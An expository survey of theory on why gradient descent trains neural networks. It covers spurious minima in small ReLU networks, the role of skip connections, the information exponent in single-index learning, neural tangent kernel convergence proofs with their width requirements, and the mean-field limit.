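Du and colleagues prove that gradient descent recovers the target if φ starts below 90°, a·a⋆ starts positive and the sum of the output weights starts no larger in absolute value than the target's. For a random v and a suitably small random a, at least one of the four pairs (±v, ±a) meets these conditions, so running gradient descent from all four is enough. But if the target's output weights nearly cancel, one of the four pairs is likely to lead to a spurious local minimum, one with a higher loss than the global minimum.

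At this minimum the filter is −w⋆, so on every patch the network's unit is active exactly when the target's unit is not. If the target's output weights add up to zero, the best a for this filter is −a⋆/(π − 1). This makes a·a⋆ negative, which keeps the filter at −w⋆.

By Du and colleagues' formulas, a·a⋆ is negative at the reversed filter exactly when

(Σa⋆ᵢ)²/‖a⋆‖² < (m + π − 1)/π.

Above this threshold, the reversed filter is only a saddle. For 25 patches the threshold is about 8.6, which fits their experiments, where random starts succeeded 50% of the time at a ratio of 0, 73% at a ratio of 4, and every time at a ratio of 9. For 100 patches the threshold is 32.5, and 90% of starts succeeded at a ratio of 25. Equal output weights have a ratio of m, which is above the threshold for any m > 1, so Brutzkus and Globerson's network had a saddle at the reversed filter and no bad minimum.

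### Shortcuts as better starting points

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Importance of Shortcut Connections in Residual Networks*, use a shortcut to avoid the reversed filter. They write the filter as 𝟏/√p + w, where p is the number of entries in a patch and 𝟏 is the vector of ones. The fixed part, 𝟏/√p, passes on a scaled average of the patch, like a skip connection. Training starts from w = 0 and rescales the whole filter to length 1 after every step. The theorem assumes the target filter is within 60° of the shortcut's direction.

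If the output weights start with the wrong sign, the filter begins to turn the wrong way. Liu and colleagues therefore make the filter learn much more slowly at first. For 25 patches, the step size is about 0.0002 for the output weights and proportional to the square of that for the filter. The filter stays within 75° of the target while the output weights adjust. As long as the angle is acute, the gradient updates to the output weights increase a·a⋆ until it is positive. The filter's step size then rises to match that of the output weights, and both layers converge exponentially fast. Liu and colleagues relate this to learning-rate warm-up, the common practice of starting training with small steps.

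The rescaled network can compute exactly the same functions with or without the shortcut. The shortcut's benefit comes entirely from where the filter starts and the assumption that the target is nearby.

The identity link has the same role in *Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation*, where Li and Yuan (2017) train a full hidden layer. Their network computes

Σⱼ σ((eⱼ + wⱼ)·x),

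where eⱼ is the j-th coordinate vector, so with small weights unit j responds mainly to input j. All output weights are 1. Let W be the matrix with columns wⱼ, and W⋆ the target's matrix. SGD finds W⋆ if the input dimension is at least 100 and neither W⋆ nor the starting W stretches any vector by more than a small constant factor.

At first the gradient may point away from W⋆. What shrinks in this phase is the difference between the total length of the target's weight vectors eⱼ + w⋆ⱼ and that of the network's. Once this difference is below 0.1, Li and Yuan show that

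−∇F(W)·(W⋆ − W) > 0.03‖W⋆ − W‖².

This condition, one-point convexity, means that the downhill direction always has a component towards W⋆. With a suitable step size, the expected squared distance to W⋆ after T further steps is of order (log T)/T, for a fixed dimension and noise level. The identity link helps because reordering the hidden units of a solution gives another equally good solution, but only one of these solutions is near the identity.

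### Spurious minima in slightly larger networks

Gradient descent from an ordinary random start often fails on the same kind of network. Safran and Shamir studied this in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017), using a target with m hidden units whose weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. Up to a rotation, this is Li and Yuan's setting with W⋆ = 0, but with at most 20 units. They ran gradient descent until the gradient almost vanished, then used exact arithmetic to bound the second and third derivatives near the end point, which proved that a local minimum lies less than 2×10⁻⁶ away.

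Spurious minima exist for every m from 6 to 20, in any input dimension of at least m. In 1,000 random starts for each size, training ended in a spurious minimum 0.3% of the time with 6 units, 34.6% with 10 and 94% with 20. In the six-unit minimum, five units nearly match one target unit each. The sixth points away from the remaining target unit, and the other five compensate by leaning slightly towards that target unit. The loss at this minimum is 0.025, compared with about 1.02 for the best constant prediction, so a run that ends there has still learned most of the target.

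A little extra width removed most of these failures. When the network had one more unit than the target, 0.1% of runs failed for a target with 8 units, but 49.1% still failed for one with 19. With two or more extra units, no run failed at any size up to 20. Safran and Shamir conjectured that enough extra width might provably remove the bad minima.

Extra width does not remove spurious minima for every target. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample whose target has three units in two dimensions, at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. The loss has a spurious minimum at every network width from three up. At this minimum in the wider networks, several units share the same direction and act as a single unit.

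A trainable linear skip connection from the input to the output removes this minimum. To see why it might help, split the ReLU into two parts:

σ(z) = |z|/2 + z/2.

A ReLU network is the sum of an even function and a linear one. For Gaussian inputs the two are uncorrelated, so the loss is a sum of two terms, one for each part. In a network without a skip connection, the hidden weights have to reduce both terms at once, and a bad minimum can occur where lowering one term would raise the other. A skip connection can bring the linear term to zero for any hidden weights, so the hidden weights only have to reduce the even term.

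Zimmermann and colleagues prove that a network has no spurious minima with non-negative output weights if the target's weight vectors lie in a plane, the target's output weights are positive and the network is at least as wide as the target. The theorem is narrower than Shamir's comparison of residual networks with linear predictors, but its conclusion is much stronger, because the loss is zero at every minimum it covers. A computer has checked the proof in the formal language Lean. Zimmermann and colleagues expect the planar condition to be unnecessary. Their result describes the loss landscape and does not bound training time.

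### The cost of finding a direction

Even a landscape without bad minima can be almost flat where training starts. The simplest example comes from learning a single-index target, y = g(u·x), which depends on the input only through its component along an unknown unit vector u. Suppose the network is a single unit g(w·x) with the correct g and ‖w‖ = 1. Its progress depends on the overlap s = w·u. At random initialization, |s| is about 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, or 0.03 for d = 1,000.

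Hermite polynomials make the dependence on s explicit. The first three, scaled to have variance 1, are

h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

When x is Gaussian and i and j are at least 1, the expected product of hᵢ(w·x) and hⱼ(u·x) is sʲ if i = j and zero otherwise. Writing g = c₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … and expanding the square gives

½E[(g(w·x) − g(u·x))²] = Σⱼ cⱼ²(1 − sʲ).

The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which cⱼ is not zero. Near s = 0 the loss is a constant minus cₖ²sᵏ, so a larger k makes the loss flatter where training starts. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) defines k as the degree of the first non-constant term in this expansion, so the definition also applies to other losses. The ReLU has k = 1, z² has k = 2, and z³ − 3z has k = 3. But z³ has k =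 1, because it equals √6h₃ + 3h₁.

They analyse one-pass SGD, which uses each example for one step and then discards it, and rescale w to length 1 after every step. A short calculation, ignoring constants, gives the number of examples it needs:

- The average gradient raises the overlap by about ηs^(k−1) per step.
- The gradient on a single example has length about √d and is mostly noise perpendicular to u. This lengthens w, and the rescaling then lowers the overlap by about η²ds.
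- For the overlap to grow from 1/√d, the gain has to exceed the loss. This limits η to about s^(k−2)/d, which is d^(−k/2).
- For k ≥ 3, solving ds/dt = ηs^(k−1) gives an escape time of about 1/(ηs^(k−2)). Substituting η = d^(−k/2) and s = d^(−1/2) gives d^(k−1) steps, and therefore d^(k−1) examples.

For k = 3 and d = 1,000, the step size is about 3×10⁻⁵, and SGD needs about a million examples to find a vector with 1,000 entries. With the same d, it would need about 1,000 examples for k = 1. For k = 2, the overlap grows exponentially, and SGD needs about d log d examples, or 7,000.

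Ben Arous and colleagues prove that this estimate is nearly exact. For k ≥ 3, many more than d^(k−1)(log d)² examples are enough for w to converge to u with a suitable step size. With many fewer than d^(k−1) examples, the overlap stays close to zero throughout, as long as the step size is not too large. The convergence result assumes that the overlap starts positive, as it does for half of random starts. For k ≥ 2, SGD uses almost all the examples in the initial search and finishes relatively quickly once the overlap is substantial.

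### Using each example more than once

The sample requirement of d^(k−1) applies to one-pass training, which uses each example once. Ben Arous and colleagues left the reuse of data for future work. Practical training reuses data heavily. The 2015 residual networks, for example, were trained with about 160 passes through CIFAR-10, though with random shifts and flips of the images.

Two consecutive steps on the same example show how reuse can help. The first step adds a multiple of x to w, and the multiple depends on the label y. This changes w·x by an amount proportional to η‖x‖², which is about ηd for Gaussian inputs. If η is of order 1/d, the change is large enough for the second gradient to depend on y nonlinearly, and the expansion includes a term in y². For the target y = h₃(u·x),

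y² = 1 + 3√2 h₂(u·x) + terms in h₄ and h₆.

The label has an information exponent of 3, but its square has an exponent of 2. The earlier calculation then suggests that training needs about d log d examples, which for d = 1,000 is thousands instead of a million. This is a heuristic argument for one target, but it shows why a one-pass lower bound need not hold for training that reuses data.

### Several directions at once

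A multi-index target depends on the input through a few unknown directions instead of one. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove that one-pass SGD needs at least about d^(k−1) examples for such targets too when k ≥ 2, and at least about d when k = 1. Earlier proofs changed the algorithm, for example by rescaling the weights or adding artificial noise, but this one covers ordinary SGD. (Lower bounds for other kinds of target belong to a later section.)

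Adding layers does not shorten the search for the relevant direction if the input enters the network only through a linear first layer and rare, very large gradients do not dominate training. At every step, each unit in the first layer adds a multiple of the current input x to its weights. As long as the average gradient is close to zero, the sum of these updates behaves like a random walk with no preferred direction, so its overlap with any particular direction stays around 1/√d.

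Upper bounds need some way to identify the directions that training does find. Shi, Wei and Liang, in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, developed a framework for this that does not require Gaussian inputs. They train both layers of a network with one hidden layer, using fresh examples at each step, and initialise it so that its output is zero. For a unit with weights w and threshold b, the first gradient is then proportional to

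G(w, b) = E[y x 1(w·x > b)],

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is an average of the inputs that activate the unit, weighted by their labels. A direction is a gradient feature if, for a random unit, G points almost exactly along it and has at least a certain length B, with at least a certain probability q. When the data form three Gaussian clusters, for example, the gradient features point along the cluster centres.

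The theorem is a learning guarantee that compares the trained network with the best network of r units whose weights all lie along gradient features. With enough hidden units and examples, the trained network's error at some step is at most the best network's loss plus a term for the imprecision of the features and a small ε. The proof shows that many units learn each of the r features in the first step, and that the network learns to combine them in later steps. Shi and colleagues apply the framework to mixtures of Gaussians, parity functions and multi-index targets, among others.

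The required width is of order r⁴/(qε⁴) if the other quantities in the bound stay constant, which is at least 10⁸ units for r = 10 and ε = 0.1. The framework's guarantee also still depends on the information exponent. For a single-index target with Gaussian inputs, G has a length of only about d^(−(k−1)/2), because a random unit overlaps so little with u. The number of examples in the theorem grows at least as fast as 1/B², which is again a million for k = 3 and d = 1,000.

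### Why the proofs stop at one layer

The formula for two ReLU units, the Hermite expansion and the split into even and linear parts all use Gaussian inputs. Some of the proofs, including those of Du and colleagues and of Li and Yuan, extend to any rotationally symmetric distribution. The inputs to a second layer are not rotationally symmetric, because they are ReLU outputs and therefore never negative. Their distribution also depends on the first layer's weights. With Gaussian inputs, the outputs of two first-layer units are independent if their weight vectors are at a right angle, and have a correlation of about 0.43 if the angle is 60°. These angles change as the first layer trains, so the second layer's input distribution changes at every step. Zimmermann and colleagues note that the closed form used in their proof has no counterpart in deeper networks.

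A known architecture lets a proof measure training progress against the target weights. Brutzkus and Globerson track the angle to w⋆, and Li and Yuan track the distance to W⋆. With stacked layers, the labels give only the target's final output, and different hidden representations can produce the same output. For example, doubling a ReLU layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the function unchanged, as does reordering the units between them. Progress in one layer is therefore hard to define without fixing the others. Proofs for three-layer networks and for layerwise training need targets with enough structure to define intermediate goals.

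The single hidden layer also keeps the gradient simple. In Du and colleagues' network, the sign of a·a⋆ determines whether the filter turns the right way. In a deeper network, the gradient for a filter depends on the Jacobians of all the later layers, which differ between examples and change during training. Liu and colleagues control the sign of a·a⋆ by letting the output weights settle while the filter barely moves. If this were extended to a third layer by squaring the step size again, the step size for 25 patches would fall from about 5×10⁻⁸ to about 2×10⁻¹⁵, ignoring constants.

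Searching for a direction raises a similar difficulty. In a single-index problem, u is a fixed direction in the input space, but a second layer should find a direction in the space of first-layer outputs, which lacks the right features until the first layer has learned them. Shi and colleagues' formula for the first gradient has the same limitation, because it averages over raw inputs, whose distribution does not change.

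Part of the Gaussian calculation becomes usable again when the network is extremely wide. If a layer has many units and the next layer's weights are random and independent, each weighted sum entering the next layer is approximately Gaussian because it adds many small independent terms. This approximation is reliable at initialisation, and a proof can keep using it during training if the weights stay close to their initial values.

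## Very wide networks whose weights barely move

If deep nonlinear networks are extremely wide, gradient descent can be proved to fit them to almost any dataset, without assuming Gaussian inputs or a planted target. Du, Lee and colleagues proved this for plain, residual and convolutional residual networks in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2019, first released in 2018). Each weight moves so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, which researchers call the lazy regime.

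### An equation for the errors

Let u be the vector of the network's outputs on the n training examples, y the vector of labels, and r = u − y the vector of errors, so that the squared loss is F = ½‖r‖². Under gradient flow the weights follow

dw/dt = −Σⱼ rⱼ∇uⱼ,

where ∇uⱼ is the gradient of the j-th output with respect to all the weights. By the chain rule, the errors then follow

dr/dt = −Θr, where Θᵢⱼ = ∇uᵢ·∇uⱼ.

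The matrix Θ is the tangent kernel. Its entry Θᵢⱼ measures how much a training step on example j changes the output on example i. The squared length of the error vector satisfies

d‖r‖²/dt = −2rᵀΘr ≤ −2λ_min(Θ)‖r‖²,

so the loss falls exponentially for as long as the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min(Θ), stays above a fixed positive number, as in the local PL argument of the first section. Gradient descent with step size η obeys nearly the same equation:

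r(k+1) = (I − ηΘ(k)) r(k) + terms of order η².

An example with two training inputs shows why the smallest eigenvalue limits the speed of training. Suppose Θ has ones on the diagonal and c off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 1 + c, which governs the average of the two errors, and 1 − c, which governs their difference. If the inputs are so alike that c = 0.99, the network learns the average of the two labels about 200 times faster than it learns the difference between them.

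The gradient-flow equation is exact for differentiable networks of any width. It does not prove convergence by itself, because Θ depends on the weights and might become singular during training.

### How width holds the kernel in place

The role of width is clearest with one hidden layer. Take the network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x),

where inputs have length 1, the output weights aⱼ are fixed at ±1, and σ is smooth with slope at most 1. Its tangent kernel is

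Θᵢₖ = (xᵢ·xₖ) · (1/m) Σⱼ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)σ′(wⱼ·xₖ).

At a random start, every entry contains an average over m independent units, so it lies within about 1/√m of its expected value. The matrix of expected values, Θ∞, depends only on the inputs, the activation function and the distribution of the starting weights. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ, is positive if the starting weights are Gaussian, no two inputs are parallel, and σ is analytic but not a polynomial.

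Four estimates then show that Θ stays close to Θ∞ during training. Constants are left out.

1. If the smallest eigenvalue of Θ stays above λ/2, then ‖r‖ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt/2).
2. Each unit's weight vector moves at a speed of at most √(n/m)‖r‖. Since ‖r‖ starts at about √n and shrinks exponentially, the total distance is at most about n/(λ√m).
3. The slopes σ′ change in proportion to this distance, and so does each entry of Θ. The eigenvalues of an n×n matrix can change by up to n times as much, which is n²/(λ√m).
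4. This change is smaller than λ/4 if m is at least of order n⁴/λ⁴.

Du and colleagues use induction over the training steps to avoid circularity, since the first estimate assumes what the last one proves. In continuous time, one can consider the first moment at which the smallest eigenvalue falls to λ/2. The estimates hold up to that moment and imply that the eigenvalue is still above λ/2 then, so the eigenvalue never reaches λ/2.

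For a fixed dataset, each unit moves a distance of about 1/√m and affects the output with a weight of 1/√m. The m small contributions add up to a change of ordinary size, which is how the network can fit its labels while every unit stays almost where it started. To a good approximation, the trained network is

f(w; x) ≈ f(w₀; x) + ∇f(w₀; x)·(w − w₀),

which is linear in the weights. Its features are the entries of ∇f(w₀; x), and they depend on the random start and not on the labels. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the name "neural tangent kernel" in 2018 and showed that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width. Du and colleagues extended this to finite width and discrete steps, and proved convergence to zero loss.

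*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) proves a version of the argument in Lean for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth bounded activation. The proof also establishes facts that informal versions tend to leave unproved, such as the existence and uniqueness of the gradient flow.

### Why depth costs more in plain networks

In a deeper network, Θ is a sum of one matrix per layer. None of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue, so a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of any one of them also holds for Θ. Du and colleagues use the matrix for the last hidden layer. But that matrix depends on the layer's inputs, and therefore on the weights of every earlier layer, and a small change in an early layer may grow as it passes through later ones.

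Suppose training changes every weight matrix by at most a fraction R of its typical size, and let Δₗ be the resulting change in the output of layer l. In a plain network,

Δₗ ≤ cΔₗ₋₁ + c′R,

where c bounds how much one layer can stretch a vector. This bound is above 1, so Δ_L may be of order c^L R. In the residual networks of the theorem, each branch carries a factor of 1/L, and the recursion becomes

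Δₗ ≤ (1 + c/L)Δₗ₋₁ + c′R/L.

As with the Jacobian bound in the first section, the growth over all layers is then at most e^c, whatever the depth. With c = 2, that is about 7, compared with about 17 billion for a plain network of 34 layers. The random error in the kernel at initialisation grows in the same way. Only more width can offset this growth, by making both R and the random error smaller.

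The theorem for plain networks therefore asks for a width of order 2^(O(L)) n⁴/λ⁴. For residual networks and large n, the main requirement is

m of order n⁴/(λ⁴L⁶).

The required width grows with depth, even though the bound appears to fall with L when written in terms of λ. The 1/L scaling enters the last layer's kernel twice, so λ shrinks as 1/L². Substituting this into the bound gives a width of n⁴L², apart from factors that depend on other properties of the data.

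### Convolutional residual networks

The proof for convolutional networks follows the same steps. Every layer has m channels at each of p positions, and a convolution copies out the patch around every position. With 3×3 patches, each value appears up to nine times, which stretches the signal by at most √9 = 3. The bound on the growth becomes e^(3c), again independent of depth. Because all positions share the same filter, the kernel for two images sums contributions from every pair of positions, one in each image. This makes the required width larger, and the step size smaller, by a factor polynomial in p.

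If the width is at least n⁴/λ⁴ times polynomial factors in L and p, gradient descent with a small constant step size drives the training loss to zero exponentially fast, with high probability over the random initialization. This result holds for any bounded labels, with all layers trained jointly.

Apart from its width, this network differs from the 2015 design in having one convolution per block, an explicit factor of 1/L, no batch normalisation, and the same grid size throughout. Its output layer has a separate weight for every channel and position, whereas the 2015 design averaged over positions. The activation must be smooth, which rules out the ReLU but allows softplus, log(1 + e^z). Training uses the full dataset at every step, without momentum.

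### ReLU networks

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved a similar theorem for ReLU networks at about the same time. They assume that any two inputs are at least δ apart and require a width polynomial in n, L and 1/δ.

The slope of a ReLU jumps when its input changes sign, so the third estimate above fails, and so does the ordinary descent lemma. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show instead that few units switch on or off near the starting weights. If no weight matrix changes by more than ω in spectral norm (the most it can stretch any unit vector), at most about mLω^(2/3) of the m units in a layer switch. Within this neighbourhood they prove substitutes for both tools from the first section. The substitute for the PL inequality is

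‖∇F‖² ≥ C · (δm/(kn²)) · F,

where k is the number of outputs and C is a constant. The distance δ enters because the gradients of different examples might otherwise cancel. The substitute for the descent lemma has an extra term, which matters less and less as the width grows.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for plain networks that is polynomial in depth. Multiplying worst-case norms, as in the plain recursion above, assumes that every layer stretches the signal as much as it can. With the usual random weights, the matrix roughly doubles a typical vector's squared length and the ReLU then halves it, so the length barely changes. Allen-Zhu and colleagues use this to show that no run of consecutive layers stretches a vector by more than a constant multiple of √L. They conclude that residual networks have no exponential advantage over plain ones when the activation is the ReLU. Du and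 colleagues also acknowledge that the exponential dependence on depth in their plain-network theorem comes from their analysis, and that special activations and careful initialisation may avoid it. Neither paper therefore explains why the 34-layer plain network of 2015 trained worse than the 18-layer one.

In other respects, the ReLU theorem covers more of the settings used in practice. It holds for SGD as well as gradient descent, and for several losses, including cross-entropy, for which it guarantees 100% training accuracy. It also extends to convolutional and residual networks. The main proof assumes that only the hidden layers are trained and that the input and output layers stay at their random initial values, but the result also holds when all layers are trained.

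### The width for CIFAR-10

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a width of n⁴ is about 6×10¹⁸, and a single fully connected layer of that width would have about 4×10³⁷ weights. With the factor L² for 110 layers, the width rises to about 8×10²². The number of steps in the theorem grows as n², and this factor alone gives 2.5 billion passes through the dataset, compared with about 160 in practice.

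The ReLU theorem does not specify the polynomial for the width. Du and colleagues give the width as n³⁰L³⁰, apparently for the first version of the paper, and n³⁰ alone is about 10¹⁴¹ when n is 50,000. Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to tighten the polynomial and attribute most of its size to worst-case bounds for the ReLU's jumps.

The required width is even larger than the fourth power alone suggests, because λ also depends on the data. If the kernel has ones on its diagonal and two images have a kernel value of 0.99, then λ is at most 0.01 and 1/λ⁴ is at least 10⁸, however well separated the other images are. Adding examples cannot raise λ, and *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) notes that λ may fall towards zero as a dataset grows and its points get closer together.

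Zhu's version has explicit constants, so the required width can be calculated. For 16 random inputs in eight dimensions and tanh activation, λ is about 0.05 to 0.07, and the theorem requires about 2.5×10¹⁵ units for a typical draw of the inputs and 5.4×10¹⁵ for the worst of ten draws. Only about 2×10⁸ units are needed to get the kernel right at the start, and the rest are needed to keep it there during training.

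### Lower widths and what they assume

Deeper networks also need only modest width to control the initial kernel. Tsipory and colleagues show that, for Gaussian weights and constant depth, a width of about n/λ₁, up to logarithms, is enough to keep the kernel's smallest eigenvalue at its expected order of magnitude. Here λ₁ is the corresponding eigenvalue for the first layer's outputs. It is again harder to control what happens once the weights move.

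Later proofs for fitting arbitrary labels require widths that grow as a smaller power of n, the number of training examples. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) cites cubic and quadratic widths for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and lowers the exponent further for very high-dimensional data. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) treats deep ReLU networks with widths linear in n. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, n² is 2.5 billion, while a width linear in n would be some multiple of 50,000.

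Much larger reductions are possible for classification if the labels suit the kernel. Let φ(x) be the gradient of the output at the starting weights, scaled to a length of about 1, and let the labels be ±1. The data have margin γ if some unit vector v satisfies

yᵢ v·φ(xᵢ) ≥ γ

for every training example. A classifier needs only the right sign on each example, so moving the weights a distance of about log(n)/γ along v is enough. For a fixed margin, the width can then be polylogarithmic, meaning a power of log n.

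*Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) proved this for one hidden layer. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (2019) extended the approach to deep networks. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2025) improved the bounds on test error for smooth activations, and *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2025) improved them for the ReLU. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

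| | Network | Width | Gap between test and training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | One hidden layer, ReLU | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) |
| *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* | Deep, ReLU | L²²/γ⁸ | e^(O(L))√(m/n)/γ |
| Taheri and colleagues | Deep, smooth | 1/γ^(6L+4) | e^(O(L))/(γ²n) |
| Li and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | L¹⁶/γ⁸ | L⁶/(γ²n) |

All four are learning guarantees, but they still require large widths unless the network is shallow and the margin is wide. With γ = 0.1, a network with one hidden layer needs 10⁸ units. With ten layers, Li and colleagues require a width of 10²⁴, which is more than n⁴ for CIFAR-10, and Taheri and colleagues require 10⁶⁴.

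The power of n disappears from the width largely because of the assumption that the data have margin γ. Without an assumption about the labels, fitting them exactly guarantees only that γ is at least √(λ/n), and for the worst labels γ equals this bound. Substituting this value turns 1/γ⁸ into n⁴/λ⁴, the same width as in the theorem for arbitrary labels.

### Fitting any labels and predicting new ones

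The theorems of Du and colleagues and of Allen-Zhu and colleagues hold for any labels, so they cannot bound the error on new data. If the labels of a two-class dataset are replaced by coin flips, both theorems still guarantee that training fits them all, but no predictor is right more than half the time on new examples labeled the same way. Du and colleagues list the test loss as an open problem.

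To say more, a theorem has to distinguish between sets of labels. Li and colleagues describe an earlier bound in which the error on new data is at most of order

√(yᵀΘ∞⁻¹y / n),

apart from a factor that depends on depth. Suppose Θ∞ has ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues then average 1, their reciprocals average at least 1, and for coin-flip labels the expected value of yᵀΘ∞⁻¹y is at least n. The bound is about 1 or more, which is useless. But if y lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue n/10, then yᵀΘ∞⁻¹y is 10, and for n = 50,000 the bound is about 0.014. Labels are easy for a lazy network when they vary along the kernel's leading eigenvectors.

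### What fixed features cost

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a sufficiently wide ReLU network with a small initial output, trained to the end, makes almost the same prediction on a new input x as the formula

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀΘ∞⁻¹y,

where θ(x) lists the kernel values between x and the n training inputs. This is kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities. The architecture and the initialisation fix those similarities before training starts. Training can adjust how much each example counts, but not which examples the network treats as alike.

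This is expensive when only a few inputs matter. In the XOR problem, each input has d binary entries and the label depends on whether two particular entries agree. Guarantees in the lazy regime need about d² examples, according to Taheri and colleagues, who also prove that SGD can manage with about d, up to logarithms. Their network has one hidden layer of constant width with quadratic activations, and the step size equals the width, which is large enough to move the weights far from their starting values. It reaches perfect test accuracy after log d steps, rounded up. For d = 1,000, that means seven steps and thousands of examples instead of about a million. (A later section covers targets that residual networks learn and kernels provably do not.)

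On real images the loss in accuracy is smaller but easy to measure. Arora and colleagues computed the exact tangent kernels of infinitely wide convolutional networks and compared them on CIFAR-10 with trained networks of the same architecture and 1,024 channels. They used the squared loss for both, without data augmentation, batch normalisation or weight decay. The table gives their test accuracies in per cent. "Pooling" means averaging each channel over all positions before the output layer.

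| Layers | Trained, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Trained, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best kernel was about six points behind the best trained network. Depth matters more than this gap suggests. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the trained network's accuracy by almost 16 points but barely changed the kernel's.

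Kernels have since become more accurate. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reached 89% with a different kind of pooling and horizontally flipped copies of the images, using a related kernel that describes an infinitely wide network with only its last layer trained. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues reached 91.2%, the best result for a pure kernel method at the time. They added altered copies of the images to expand the training set twentyfold, to a million images, for which a kernel matrix has 10¹² entries. The best 110-layer residual network of 2015 was still more accurate, at 93.57%, but this comparison is less controlled than the one in the table because the residual network also used batch normalisation and a different form of augmentation.

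### Whether finite networks are lazy

Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach argued in 2018 that results in the lazy regime may be too simple to explain the success of deep learning. Arora and colleagues answered that their kernels at least perform well on CIFAR-10, but because a performance gap remained, they concluded that the theory could not yet fully explain neural networks.

Good accuracy is weak evidence that real networks work like their kernels. In the shallow rows of the table the kernel wins, by up to seven points, but if a network with 1,024 channels were in the lazy regime, the two accuracies should agree. A large gap in either direction counts against it. (The three-layer network without pooling is a special case, because it never reached full training accuracy.)

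The deeper rows are a sharper test of whether the trained networks stayed lazy. A lazy finite network would predict with its own starting kernel, which is a noisy copy of the infinite one. Arora and colleagues built such kernels from random networks with 128 channels and found that they could score about five points lower than the exact kernel, even on the easy task of telling aeroplanes from cars. A lazy finite network should therefore do somewhat worse than the exact kernel. With pooling and four or more layers, the trained networks did five to seven points better, which suggests that their features changed during training and that the change helped.

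A more modest defence is that networks are lazy early in training. According to Arora and colleagues, Jaehoon Lee and colleagues observed in 2019 that the linear approximation stays close to the real network for the first few iterations. That is plausible for any smooth model, since the weights have not yet moved far, but it does not describe the network that training eventually produces.

Some measurements do fit the theory. In experiments by Taheri and colleagues, the total distance the weights travelled stayed roughly constant as the width grew, and sometimes shrank. The lazy regime predicts a constant distance, because each of the m units moves only about 1/√m. Their theorem also allows the distance to grow with the width, but very slowly. With ten layers, the network must be 10⁶⁴ times as wide for the weights to be allowed to move ten times as far.

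Allen-Zhu and colleagues plotted the loss around the path of SGD for a 19-layer plain network and for residual networks of 32 and 110 layers, with step sizes starting at 0.1. The weights in practical training often leave the neighbourhood that the theorem covers, but in these experiments the gradient stayed large enough, relative to the loss, for a step along it to make good progress. This supports the PL-type inequality as a description of practical training, and it is compatible with features that change. Great width does not by itself keep the features fixed. Each unit moves so little because of the factor of 1/√m in front of the output, and other scalings let the features change even at infinite width.

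## Limits of infinite width and depth

Dividing the output by m instead of √m takes a network with one hidden layer out of the lazy regime:

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x).

If every unit in this network moved only about 1/√m, as in the lazy regime, the average of their contributions would also change by only about 1/√m, which vanishes as m grows. To change the output by an amount of order 1, the units must move a distance of order 1, however many there are. The gradient for a single unit is of order 1/m, so the step size must grow in proportion to m.

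### A network as a distribution of units

The output is now an average over units, so it depends only on the distribution ρ of the pairs (a, w):

f(x) = ∫ aσ(w·x) dρ(a, w).

As the width m grows, the distribution of the randomly initialized units approaches a fixed limit. In this mean-field limit, gradient flow moves the units like interacting particles, where each particle's velocity depends on its own position and on the distribution of all the particles.

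Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved a global optimality result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. The loss is convex in ρ, the distribution of units, because mixing two distributions half and half averages their outputs, and the squared and logistic losses are convex in the output. Convexity alone does not guarantee that training reaches a global optimum, because gradient flow moves units continuously and cannot delete a unit in one place and create it in another. For example, if all the units start at the same point, they stay together, and the network never does better than a single unit.

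Here θ denotes the pair (a, w), and V(θ) is the rate at which the loss changes when a small amount of units with weights θ is added to the mixture. Training stops when V has zero slope at every unit present. A global minimum also requires V to be zero at those units and negative nowhere. A bad stationary distribution is therefore one where adding some absent unit would lower the loss, but V has zero slope at every existing unit, so training does not move any of them towards it.

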